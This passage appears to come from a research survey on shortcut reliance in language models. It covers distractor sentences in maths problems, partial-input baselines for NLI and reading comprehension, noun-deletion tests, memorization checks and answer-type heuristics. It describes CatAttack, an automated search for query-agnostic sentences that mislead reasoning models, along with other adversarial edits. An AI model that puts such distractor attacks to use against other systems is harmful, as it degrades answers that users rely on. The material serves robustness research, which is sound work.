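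Some of these errors may come from the fair assumption that facts stated in a school exercise are normally meant to be used. Telling Codex that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its score from 72.4% to 77.8%, so that assumption probably explains only part of the loss. Taking the most common of 20 answers raised the score further, to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 answers was correct for 99.7% of the altered problems, so Codex could nearly always solve the problem, but the extra sentence made it less likely to do so on any one attempt.

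### Statements that look as if they count

GSM-IC's sentences came from templates, and many are easy for a person to dismiss. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) wrote irrelevant statements that look much more like part of the calculation. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with variable names and numbers, then made a version with these statements called GSM-NoOp, after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

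A longer problem may be harder regardless of what the extra words mean. As a rough control for length, Mirzadeh and colleagues also made versions with an added clause that does affect the answer. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Model | Template problems | One more relevant clause | An irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 63.4 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 80.7 | 30.0 |
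| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 93.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 94.3 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 95.4 | 77.4 |

Adding a clause that changed the answer lowered GPT-4o's score by one point, while adding a statement that didn't affect the answer lowered it by 32. Length and extra steps therefore explain very little of the larger drop. They explain more for Phi-3-mini, which also struggled with the relevant clause.

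These figures suggest that models often turned a statement into an operation because of its wording. For instance, Mirzadeh and colleagues noticed that models tended to treat any mention of a discount as a multiplication. They conclude more broadly that current models match patterns from their training data and don't carry out genuine logical reasoning, but the figures don't support that much. GPT-4o still solved 63% of the altered problems, which a model that always used every number could hardly do.

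Worked examples did little to correct this. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, all without the irrelevant statement, so the model only had to repeat the steps with new numbers. Llama3-8B's score stayed within its usual variation, although some models that were weaker on ordinary problems improved a lot. Eight examples that contained irrelevant statements didn't help Llama3-8B either. Shi and colleagues had seen a small gain from a similar change, with Codex rising from 72.4% to 76.8% after one worked example with an irrelevant statement.

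Some of the added statements could reasonably be read as relevant. One problem asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The official answer is $60, the difference between the full purchases of $90 and $30. Both o1 models removed the donated items first and answered $39. A person might do the same, assuming the "if" clause was there for a reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues give no human score for GSM-NoOp, and Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of some children and even adults. Part of the drop may therefore come from awkward questions, but this doesn't explain errors on the kiwi problem, where the added detail is plainly irrelevant.

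### One sentence for every problem

Both teams fitted each distractor to a particular problem. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, instead looked for sentences that would distract a model on any maths problem, and called the method CatAttack. They targeted DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which is a model trained to write out a long series of steps before it answers.

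Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, so the researchers searched for misleading edits using a cheaper related model, DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o added text before or after a problem, V3 answered, and a third model judged whether the answer was wrong, for up to 20 rounds per problem. The search found a misleading edit for 574 of the 1,618 problems that V3 could normally solve, and 114 of those also led R1 to an answer marked as wrong. When the researchers checked such cases by hand, only 60% of the altered problems still meant the same as the original, and R1 was actually wrong in about 80% of those, so about half of its apparent failures were real.

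Rajeev and colleagues took three sentences from the genuine ones, choosing sentences that don't depend on the problem. One is advice, "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments." Another is trivia about cats sleeping for most of their lives. The third is a question, "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

The advice shows how an irrelevant remark can change a calculation. Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and recovers the opening cost in ten months, so her monthly revenue is 2,500 + 1,500 = $4,000. With the advice added, the model answered $4,625, which is the revenue she would need if she saved a fifth of her profit and repaid the cost from the rest (2,500 / 0.8 + 1,500). The model seems to have treated the advice as one of the problem's conditions, much as o1-mini did with the small kiwis.

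In the main result, the three sentences tripled R1's error rate on 225 new problems, from 1.5% to 4.5%. The 4.5% counts a problem as an error if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, so the model had three chances to fail. A model that failed at random 1.5% of the time would fail at least once in three tries on 1 − 0.985³, or 4.4%, of problems. It is unclear from the paper whether the 1.5% baseline allowed for this. If it didn't, the tripling could come almost entirely from the extra tries.

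The results for single sentences avoid that problem. The advice multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, and the question about 175 doubled it. The counts are small, since 1.5% of 225 problems is between three and four. If the results follow the order in which the paper introduces the sentences, the cat sentence had no effect on R1 (a factor of 1.0) and multiplied the error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs by 1.24. The paper's abstract nevertheless uses a sentence about cats as its example of one that more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

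The evidence that a completely unrelated sentence misleads a reasoning model is weak. The two sentences that affected R1 both contain a number, and one of them suggests an answer. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), irrelevant or random context only slightly lowered the score that most of the tested models gave to the correct next word, with an instruction-tuned Llama model as an exception. Related text sometimes helped. Llama-3.1-8B tended to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football", but after a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia, it moved towards "Spanish".

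Rajeev and colleagues also report that the sentences they added made answers longer. R1's response was more than 1.5 times its original length in 28% of cases, and o1's in 26%. Response length varies between runs anyway, and the study doesn't report how often rerunning the unaltered problem produces an increase this large.

### Finding a sentence that shares no words with the question

In the tests so far, something extra in the text misleads the model. A model that relies on shared words should also fail when there are none to match. Modarressi and colleagues built NoLiMa (2025), short for No Literal Matching, to test this in long documents. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), one sentence in a long stretch of irrelevant text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The question and the sentence share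 no useful words, so a model has to connect the opera house with the city to answer.

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports how two small open models from Alibaba performed as the text grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens (word pieces). It also gives results for QA-1, apparently a long-document task built from SQuAD questions. As the first section explained, SQuAD questions usually share words with the sentences that answer them.

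| Accuracy (%) | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B on NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-4B on NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B on QA-1 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B on QA-1 | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |

At the longest length, both models kept almost nine-tenths of their accuracy on QA-1, but on NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B kept less than half and Qwen3-4B about an eighth. The low scores at 4,000 tokens may partly reflect missing knowledge, such as where the Semper Opera House is. Missing knowledge would affect answers at every length, though, so it can't explain the further drop in longer texts. The two tasks differ in more than wording, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap comes from shared words alone.

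### Telling the failures apart

A model could give a wrong answer on any of these tests because it matched words, used an irrelevant detail, or never found the right sentence. Changing the input in different ways would show which of these caused the error.

If a model errs because it is matching words, rewriting the misleading text in different words should remove the error. HANS is the clearest case, because its hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise. The error in the kiwi problem would survive such a rewrite. A model that subtracts the small kiwis has correctly linked the number five to them, but it wrongly treats that number as relevant to the question. The evidence is the model's working, which includes the five.

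GSM-IC mixes these two failures. For example, a sentence about Jeanne's father repeats a name from the problem and adds an irrelevant number, so either could cause a drop in accuracy. The model's written steps sometimes reveal which one caused an error, as in the example with Maria's soap, but not always, as with the $96 answer.

A model can answer wrongly without any distractor if it fails to find the relevant sentence. In that case, its accuracy should fall as the text gets longer and recover when someone points out the sentence. The Qwen results partly fit this pattern. The same paper's method, which adjusts how the model represents word positions based on the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens, so some of its errors at that length were not due to missing knowledge. Even with the method, accuracy at 32,000 tokens was only 29.1%.

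Asking a model for its evidence is a more direct check. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa so that a model must cite the supporting sentence as well as answer, in texts of up to a million characters. If a model cites the sentence about Yuki but gives the wrong name, it found the evidence but failed to use it. If it gives the right name but cites something else, it may have guessed. As its title indicates, the paper identifies finding the evidence as the main weakness.

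### Whether reasoning models resist distractors

Most of these results come from small or old models, and newer reasoning models may no longer have this problem. Writing out its steps may help a model identify an irrelevant detail and leave it out. On GSM-NoOp, o1-preview's score fell by 15 points, compared with 32 for GPT-4o, and even on the least favourable reading of CatAttack, R1 still answered more than 95% of the problems correctly.

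Writing out the steps is not enough by itself, though. o1-mini, also a reasoning model, lost 28 points on GSM-NoOp, nearly as many as GPT-4o. On the kiwi problem, it correctly calculated Sunday's total as 88, then wrote, incorrectly, that the five small kiwis had to be subtracted.

Hidden reasoning steps may protect against distractors even less than written ones. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, studied COCONUT, a method in which a model passes internal vectors from one step to the next instead of written words. When they swapped these vectors between unrelated questions, the accuracy of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters went from 60.9% to 61.0%, whereas swapping written steps lowered it from 62.8% to 43.4%. The hidden steps barely affected the answer, so they are very unlikely to have filtered out distractors. The researchers also added passages before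 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require several facts. The passages were related to the correct answer but didn't state it, and the researchers report that COCONUT models consistently relied on such cues.

The arithmetic studies only cover models up to early 2025, such as R1 and o3-mini. Given the gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview, it is reasonable to expect that the largest models of 2026 lose less, but not to conclude that the loss has gone. The 2026 results on named models are for much smaller ones and don't support the reply. In the *EXCISE* experiments described in the previous section, a well-matched distractor still changed many answers from Llama models with 8 billion parameters. On NoLiMa, Qwen3-4B did worse at every length than Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from an earlier generation, though its smaller size may have hurt it more than the newer training helped.

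## Answering from part of the input

Researchers can test for shortcuts by removing text that a person would need and checking whether a model still answers correctly. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual steps of this partial-input test. Researchers choose which part of each example to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a new model from scratch on the cut training set, and score it on the cut test set.

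For natural language inference (NLI), the partial-input model is usually trained on the hypothesis alone. A hypothesis doesn't show whether it follows from an unseen premise, so the model should do no better than always giving the most frequent label. If it does better, something in the hypotheses must predict the labels. The score is therefore evidence about the dataset, but it isn't direct evidence about models trained on complete examples, because the partial-input model never saw one.

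### Labelling a hypothesis without its premise

Two teams published this result for both MNLI and SNLI, an older NLI corpus whose premises are photo captions. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used a simple classifier that treats a text as a collection of words and word pairs. Without seeing any premises, it labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, while always choosing the most frequent label would have scored 34.3%. On MNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most frequent label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reported slightly higher scores with a neural network, 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI.

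To find the words that gave labels away, Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each word in a hypothesis goes with each label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

In one count of words in SNLI, 88% of the 108 uses of "sleeping" and all 52 uses of "Nobody" were in contradictions. Photo captions mostly describe people doing things, so a quick way to contradict one is to write that the person is asleep or that nobody is there. For neutral hypotheses, workers often added a detail that the caption didn't settle, which made "tall" and "because" cues for neutral. For entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal".

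SNLI's instructions may have introduced some of these cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the instructions illustrated entailment with "Two dogs are running through a field" and "There are animals outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most typical of entailment in the finished dataset. Length is also a cue, since the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so a classifier has to combine many cues to reach 67% accuracy.

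Poliak and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets. On six, the model did better than guessing the most frequent label every time, but it did not always rely on a shortcut. In one dataset, the hypotheses state properties of people and things in an event, and the model correctly judged that "experts" were sentient and a "campaign" was not. These judgments draw on prior knowledge that also holds outside the dataset. The model scored 86.6% there, higher than the best published system with access to the premises (80.6%). In another dataset, a program had made hypotheses by replacing words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements often made the sentence ungrammatical. Of 50 hypotheses that the model correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it correctly labelled as not entailed. Relying on grammar is a shortcut here because it predicts the label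 only as a result of how the dataset was built.

### Questions without passages, and passages without questions

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran the same kind of test on five reading-comprehension datasets. To make a passage-only version, they gave each passage a random question. To make a question-only version, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the possible answers among them. The table gives F1 for SQuAD and accuracy in per cent for the other datasets.

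| Dataset | Complete input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 sentences from a story, and the question is the next sentence with a word missing. The rest of that sentence is often enough to guess a missing verb, and the model in the first row did slightly better without the story. The second row comes from a stronger model. On bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks, a passage-only model got more than half the answers right in 14 of them. In one task, a model scored 91% with only the question and 93% with the passage as well.

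Who-did-What takes its questions from news stories and removes a person's name from each. It offers 3.5 candidate answers on average, so guessing would be right roughly 30% of the time. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that their models had learned facts about particular people. The CNN dataset also uses news stories, but it replaces the names with placeholders, which prevents this.

Later researchers tested questions meant to require facts from two paragraphs. According to Ho and colleagues, models that couldn't combine paragraphs still answered a large portion of them.

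### What a low score leaves open

Kaushik and Lipton concluded that SQuAD was unusually well designed because models given only the question or only the passage scored low on it. Yet Jia and Liang had already cut the scores of sixteen SQuAD models by more than half by inserting one sentence into each passage. The two results are compatible because word overlap is a relation between the question and the passage, so a model that sees only one of them cannot detect it.

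Feng and colleagues made this point with an artificial dataset of six code letters, in which the premise is A, C or E and the hypothesis is B, D or F. A with B means entailment, A with F means contradiction and A with D means neutral. The other six pairs are labelled so that each letter appears equally often with each label. A model that sees only the premise or only the hypothesis therefore can do no better than guess, while a model that sees both can score 100% by memorizing the nine pairs.

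Something similar happens in SNLI itself. A BERT model trained only on hypotheses scored 70.1%. Adding one word, the last noun of the premise, raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had got wrong. For instance, the model wrongly labelled "The young boy is crying" as entailment, but correctly chose contradiction once it also saw the word "camera". The most similar training examples were about children smiling at cameras. A low partial-input score therefore rules out only cues in the part of the input the model saw.

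### Questions cut to a word or two

A partial-input test needs a new model. In contrast, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, cut down the input of models that had trained on complete examples. On SQuAD, they left the passage intact and shortened the question. They measured the importance of each word as the model's confidence in its answer minus its confidence without that word:

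g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

Here x is the question, xᵢ is one of its words, y is the model's original answer and f is the probability the model assigns to y. To save time, they estimated each word's importance from the model's gradients. They then deleted one of the least important words, re-estimated the importance of the rest, and repeated this for as long as the answer stayed the same.

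Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When every word of the question except "did" was deleted, it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. The deletions shortened SQuAD questions to an average of 2.3 words and SNLI hypotheses to 1.5. Crowdworkers scored 80.6 F1 on a sample of the original SQuAD questions and 31.7 on the shortened ones.

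The model may still have used the rest of the question. Nobody had trained it to be unsure about fragments, so its confidence when given only "did" may reveal little about how it handles whole questions. When the researchers trained their models further to be uncertain about shortened inputs, they could cut the average SQuAD question only to 5.0 words, while accuracy on complete questions barely changed (77.4% before, 78.0% after).

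Another example is more telling because less of the question is removed. A passage says where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised. The question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word removed was "Broncos". Without it, a person can't know which team the question is about, but the model still gave the Broncos' location with about the same confidence. A stronger test would replace "Broncos" with "Panthers", because then a model that kept its answer would be wrong.

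The SQuAD model in these experiments is from 2017, and its results can't be applied to current language models. The tests on edited programming tasks in the first section are more relevant to current models. They used newer models, which also managed without much of the text as long as one strong cue remained.

### Answer options that attract a model

A model can also favour an answer regardless of the question or passage. In *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Lin, Zou and Ding (2021) looked for this in RACE, a dataset of nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Their models were all fine-tuned encoders that scored each option separately and chose the highest-scoring one.

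Researchers tested 8,372 answer options from RACE on questions about other passages, where the options were irrelevant. Each option's interference score is the share of questions on which a model scored it above all four real options. For an ideal model, the interference score would always be zero. Options such as "all the above" reached about 0.8. An ordinary sentence, "The passage doesn't tell us the end of the story of the movie", averaged about 0.34.

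They then replaced one wrong option in each question with one of these "magnet" options. The table shows accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Original options | With "A, B and C" | With the movie sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 61.4 | 9.4 | 38.1 |
| ALBERT-large | 75.2 | 6.4 | 50.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.6 | 29.7 | 79.8 |

The movie sentence is the fairer measure because "A, B and C" is a claim about the other options and so isn't really irrelevant, although a careful reader would still reject it. Twenty people answered 20 questions, half of them altered, and did no worse on the altered ones (94% correct) than on the unaltered ones (90%).

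A model without this preference should gain from the swap, because an obviously irrelevant option leaves only three to choose from. After Lin and colleagues retrained BERT-base with an extra irrelevant option in every training question, it scored 60.1% on the ordinary questions and 67.0% with the movie sentence. The original BERT-base's loss of 23 points therefore understates the effect. RoBERTa-large, the most accurate model, lost only five points with the same sentence. Today's language models usually see all four options together and can answer without any training on RACE, so these figures don't show how they behave.

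### Deleting the nouns

The models in the NLI results above had learned a dataset's patterns from its training examples. A large language model doesn't need those examples to do the task, but its training data may have included the test items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to find out whether such models can still do the task on damaged input because they use shortcuts or because they remember the benchmark.

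They mainly damage the data by deleting every noun from both sentences. In an SNLI example that Gururangan and colleagues quote, the hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" would become "A is not taking for any of her". A person can't tell what the sentence is about, but "not" still points to contradiction. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuned encoders depend little on nouns, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated that work. After training only on pairs without nouns, RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, scored 85.8% on intact MNLI, two points less than after normal training.

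The study compared MNLI with Adversarial NLI (ANLI), for which people wrote hypotheses that fooled strong models. The table gives accuracy on intact MNLI and retention, which is the share of above-chance accuracy that remains after nouns are removed.

| Model | MNLI, intact (%) | Retention on MNLI (%) | Retention on ANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 19 |
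| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8 | 43 | 38 |

The models that answer directly kept 36–72% on MNLI and 14–29% on ANLI. Size made little difference. Of the two OLMo models, which were trained on the same data, the larger kept only slightly more, despite having more than four times as many parameters.

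For most of the language models, these figures are centred accuracy, introduced in the first section, which corrects for a model's leaning towards one label. Suppose that, on text without nouns, a model gives "neutral" an average score of 0.7, "contradiction" 0.2 and "entailment" 0.1. For one pair, it gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Its raw answer is neutral, but contradiction is 0.2 above its average and neutral is 0.2 below, so the centred answer is contradiction. The correction matters a great deal here because, without the nouns, Muse Glimmer gave 96% of MNLI pairs the same label. Mistral Large 3 returned no scores to correct, which may be why its MNLI figure is the lowest.

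The gap between the benchmarks doesn't by itself show that models use shortcuts on MNLI, because answering ANLI correctly may depend more on nouns. Deleting numbers also affected the two benchmarks differently, leaving the open models with 96–98% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 65–71% on ANLI.

ANLI also contains cues. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced the dataset, reports that a RoBERTa model trained only on ANLI's hypotheses scored 42.6% and 41.5% on the two later rounds, above the one-third expected from guessing. With the premises included, the same model scored only slightly higher, at 43.3% and 43.0%. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's results, five of the six language models with centred scores for both tests kept more of their ANLI performance when the whole premise was missing than when only the nouns were. Those five must have been using the intact hypotheses,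 with the help of cues or previously learned facts.

Grok 4.7, the only model that reasons before answering, kept almost as much on ANLI as on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis write that every other system kept at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, but their figures for Mistral Large 3 are 36% on MNLI and 23% on ANLI. Grok still differs from the other models, mainly because it kept more on ANLI (38%) than any of them. But it answered only 400 items per task, without the correction for label bias. With so few items, its MNLI retention could vary by about ten points in either direction by chance. One model is also too few to establish that reasoning caused the difference.

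### Checking for memory of the benchmark

If a model can still answer correctly when the input is damaged because it remembers the test items, it should do best on the items it has seen. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used three methods to look for signs that models had seen the test items.

They first hid one word of an item and had Qwen3.8-27B guess it. The model was often right when the word also appeared in the other sentence, but this only showed that it could copy. When the word appeared nowhere else in the item, the model guessed correctly 29% of the time on MNLI and 27–34% on the three rounds of ANLI, so it didn't seem to have memorized MNLI especially well.

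The next check used the least probable words in each text. If a model gives even those a fairly high probability, it was probably trained on the text or something close to it. By this measure, OLMo 3 32B showed the strongest signs of having been trained on the first two rounds of ANLI or similar text. Qwen3.8-27B showed no such pattern.

OLMo's makers publish its training data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could also search it for exact 13-word matches with the benchmarks. They used the data for the previous version, OLMo 2, because an index for OLMo 3 wasn't ready. They found 72% and 71% of the premises from ANLI's first two rounds, which come from Wikipedia, but only 21% of MNLI's premises. They rarely found the hypotheses of either benchmark (1–4% of the longer ones). This suggests that OLMo had seen more of ANLI's text than of MNLI's, yet it did far worse on ANLI without nouns.

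Comparisons within each benchmark gave the same result. Across 80 of them, items with premises in the training data lost about as much from the damage as other items did. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in seven comparisons, with differences in both directions, and chance alone would produce about four. Memorization is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for OLMo, although a search for exact matches misses paraphrased copies. The question is more open for the other models, because their makers don't publish their training data.

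If cues in the hypothesis keep a model's score up, removing the nouns should lower the score less on items whose labels can be guessed from the hypothesis. To test this shortcut explanation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on MNLI's hypotheses and called an item easy if the classifier labelled it correctly. Qwen3.8-27B and both OLMo models did lose less on easy items than on hard ones, by 2.0 to 7.5 points. None of the hosted models, which the researchers could only query through a provider, showed this pattern, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed a reliable advantage for easy items only when the whole premise was missing. The hosted models may use cues that the classifier didn't capture, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis can't rule out that these models memorized MNLI.

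### New items with and without the cues

To rule out memory, the researchers built 368 items that no model could have seen. The premises come from Wikipedia pages created or written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not under test wrote most of the hypotheses. They followed MNLI's instructions and examples for 168 items, and instructions to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions, for another 148. The remaining 52 items pair a sentence from the first version of a Wikipedia article with one from its current version. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended label, and the researchers kept only those where the labels matched.

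The table gives retention in per cent for the two written styles after removing the nouns and after keeping only nouns and verbs, which drops function words such as "the", "of" and "not".

| Model | No nouns: MNLI style | No nouns: cue-free | Only nouns and verbs: MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
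| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items, though the difference was only four points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested kept less on these items. Memorization can't explain either result. Grok also follows the noun pattern, so its unusual result on ANLI doesn't mean it is unaffected by these cues.

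The reversal is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems, because negation is part of a sentence's meaning as well as a cue. Deleting "never" from "You have never outwitted me" turns a contradiction into an entailment, so even a model that reads perfectly would answer incorrectly. In the new items, 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions contain a negation word and none of the cue-free ones do, so removing function words would hurt accuracy more on the MNLI-style items whether or not the model relied on a shortcut.

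Noun removal has a similar weakness, since that sentence and its premise, "You outwitted me", contain no nouns. A model could still find the contradiction by comparing the two. Removing the whole premise prevents this comparison, and the six language models with centred scores then kept 17–39% of their above-chance performance on MNLI itself, well below the 47–70% they kept without nouns. Cues in the hypothesis probably account for a good part of the performance that remains after noun removal, but the remaining words of the premise seem to matter as well.

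The new items also have limits. Most got a label from only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The cue-free hypotheses are longer, so the styles differ in more than their cues. The MNLI-style items exaggerate MNLI's cues. The classifier trained on MNLI's hypotheses labelled 65.5% of the MNLI-style items correctly, compared with 54.3% for MNLI itself and 41.9% for the cue-free items. These stronger cues may be one reason why, on these items, the hosted models also lost less on easy items than on hard ones, although they had shown little sign of this on MNLI.

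### Knowing the answer already

A model might also answer without using the text because it learned the answer during training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies evidence passages for each question. They damaged or removed the passages and left the questions intact.

The BioASQ questions themselves seem to contain no useful cue. A classifier trained only on their wording scored 64.5% on recent test sets, slightly less than always giving the more common answer (64.9%). Yet five language models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance without any evidence. The same models kept 26–51% on MNLI without premises. Both ranges are based on the probability that a model scores a random "yes" question higher than a random "no" question, rather than on accuracy, because the models leaned towards "yes" on damaged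 BioASQ items.

When the evidence was reduced to nouns and verbs, the models kept 83–96% of their performance on BioASQ, compared with 38–47% on MNLI. The most likely explanation is that they drew on biomedical knowledge, though they may also have memorized the benchmark. On BioASQ's questions with short factual answers, the models depended on the evidence about equally whether the questions were older or newer than their training data, which is evidence against memorization. It is harder to rule out for the questions in this test, because there are too few from each year to make the same comparison.

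A high score on partial input can have three causes: memory of the benchmark, a shortcut, or prior knowledge. A model that remembers the benchmark should no longer score well on newly written items, and one that uses a shortcut should no longer score well on items written without the cue. A model that relies on prior knowledge should still score well after both changes, but not on questions about facts it couldn't know, such as events after its training. Only the shortcut results from a flaw in how people wrote the items, though prior knowledge also makes a test of reading less valid.

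### Cues a model could use and cues it does use

Results from partial inputs don't show how a model answers when it has the whole input. Gururangan and colleagues investigated this by splitting the test sets into items their hypothesis-only classifier got right and items it got wrong. On MNLI, the best of three NLI models from that period scored 87.6% on the items the classifier got right and 64.1% on those it got wrong. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. But a model that used only the classifier's cues would fail on almost every item in the second group, where those cues mislead. A score of 64.1% means that the model was also using the premise, at least on many of those items.

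Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They selected SNLI examples that simple models had labelled correctly, mostly from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise she was in a lush green field, so the label was contradiction. In the new premise the ox was carrying her through the Sahara, so the label became entailment.

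A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer and fail. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI, got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples right. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it scored only 42% when the correct label changed from neutral to entailment. Extra detail in the hypothesis is a typical cue for neutral in SNLI, and the edits left that detail in place, so the cue may have outweighed the premise in these cases.

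Newer models scored 93–98% on intact cue-free items, as reported in the first section. They can therefore manage without the cues, but they may still use a cue when one is present.

To show that a model uses a cue, researchers have to change the cue within one example and keep the correct answer the same. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes this method for language models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong. The researchers move a cue within the record of the agent's steps but leave the error in place, so any change in the judgement must come from the cue. In NLI, the equivalent would be to remove "never" from a contradiction and reword it so that it still contradicts the premise. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis come close to this with their two styles, but they compare different sentences, not two versions of the same one.

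## Answer type, position and sentence pattern

A model that finds the right sentence in a SQuAD passage by matching words needs a second cue to pick the answer from that sentence, and the form of the text can provide one.

### A person for "who", a date for "when"

*Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) describes a heuristic for answering questions by choosing a span of the type the question calls for, preferably one with many of the question's words nearby.

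A crude version of the heuristic counts how many of the question's content words are within five words of each candidate answer. In the invented passage "Maria Holt designed the iron bridge in 1902. Peter Lund painted it in 1910," the candidates for "Who designed the bridge?" are Maria Holt and Peter Lund. Maria Holt has both "designed" and "bridge" within five words, while Peter Lund has only "bridge", so the heuristic correctly picks Maria Holt.

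The question "When did Peter Lund paint the bridge?" has two candidate answers, 1902 and 1910. Four of the question's words are within range of 1902 ("bridge" before it, and "Peter", "Lund" and "painted" after it), but only the last three are within range of 1910, so the heuristic wrongly picks 1902. To get 1910, a reader has to notice the full stop and work out that "it" means the bridge.

Weissenborn and colleagues built a small neural model that follows the heuristic closely. It scores every span of up to ten words on how well the span's type fits the question and how many question words surround it. The model reached an F1 of 56.2 on SQuAD's development set, compared with 19.7 for the word-counting baseline in the first section.

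Their second model, FastQA, reads the passage in order with a recurrent network, so it can learn more than the heuristic. An early version scored 58.2. Marking each passage word that also occurred in the question raised the score to 71.8. Although it lacked the elaborate layer that most rivals used to compare question and passage, the finished model scored 77.1 on the test set, close to the 77.9 of the best rival single model at the time.

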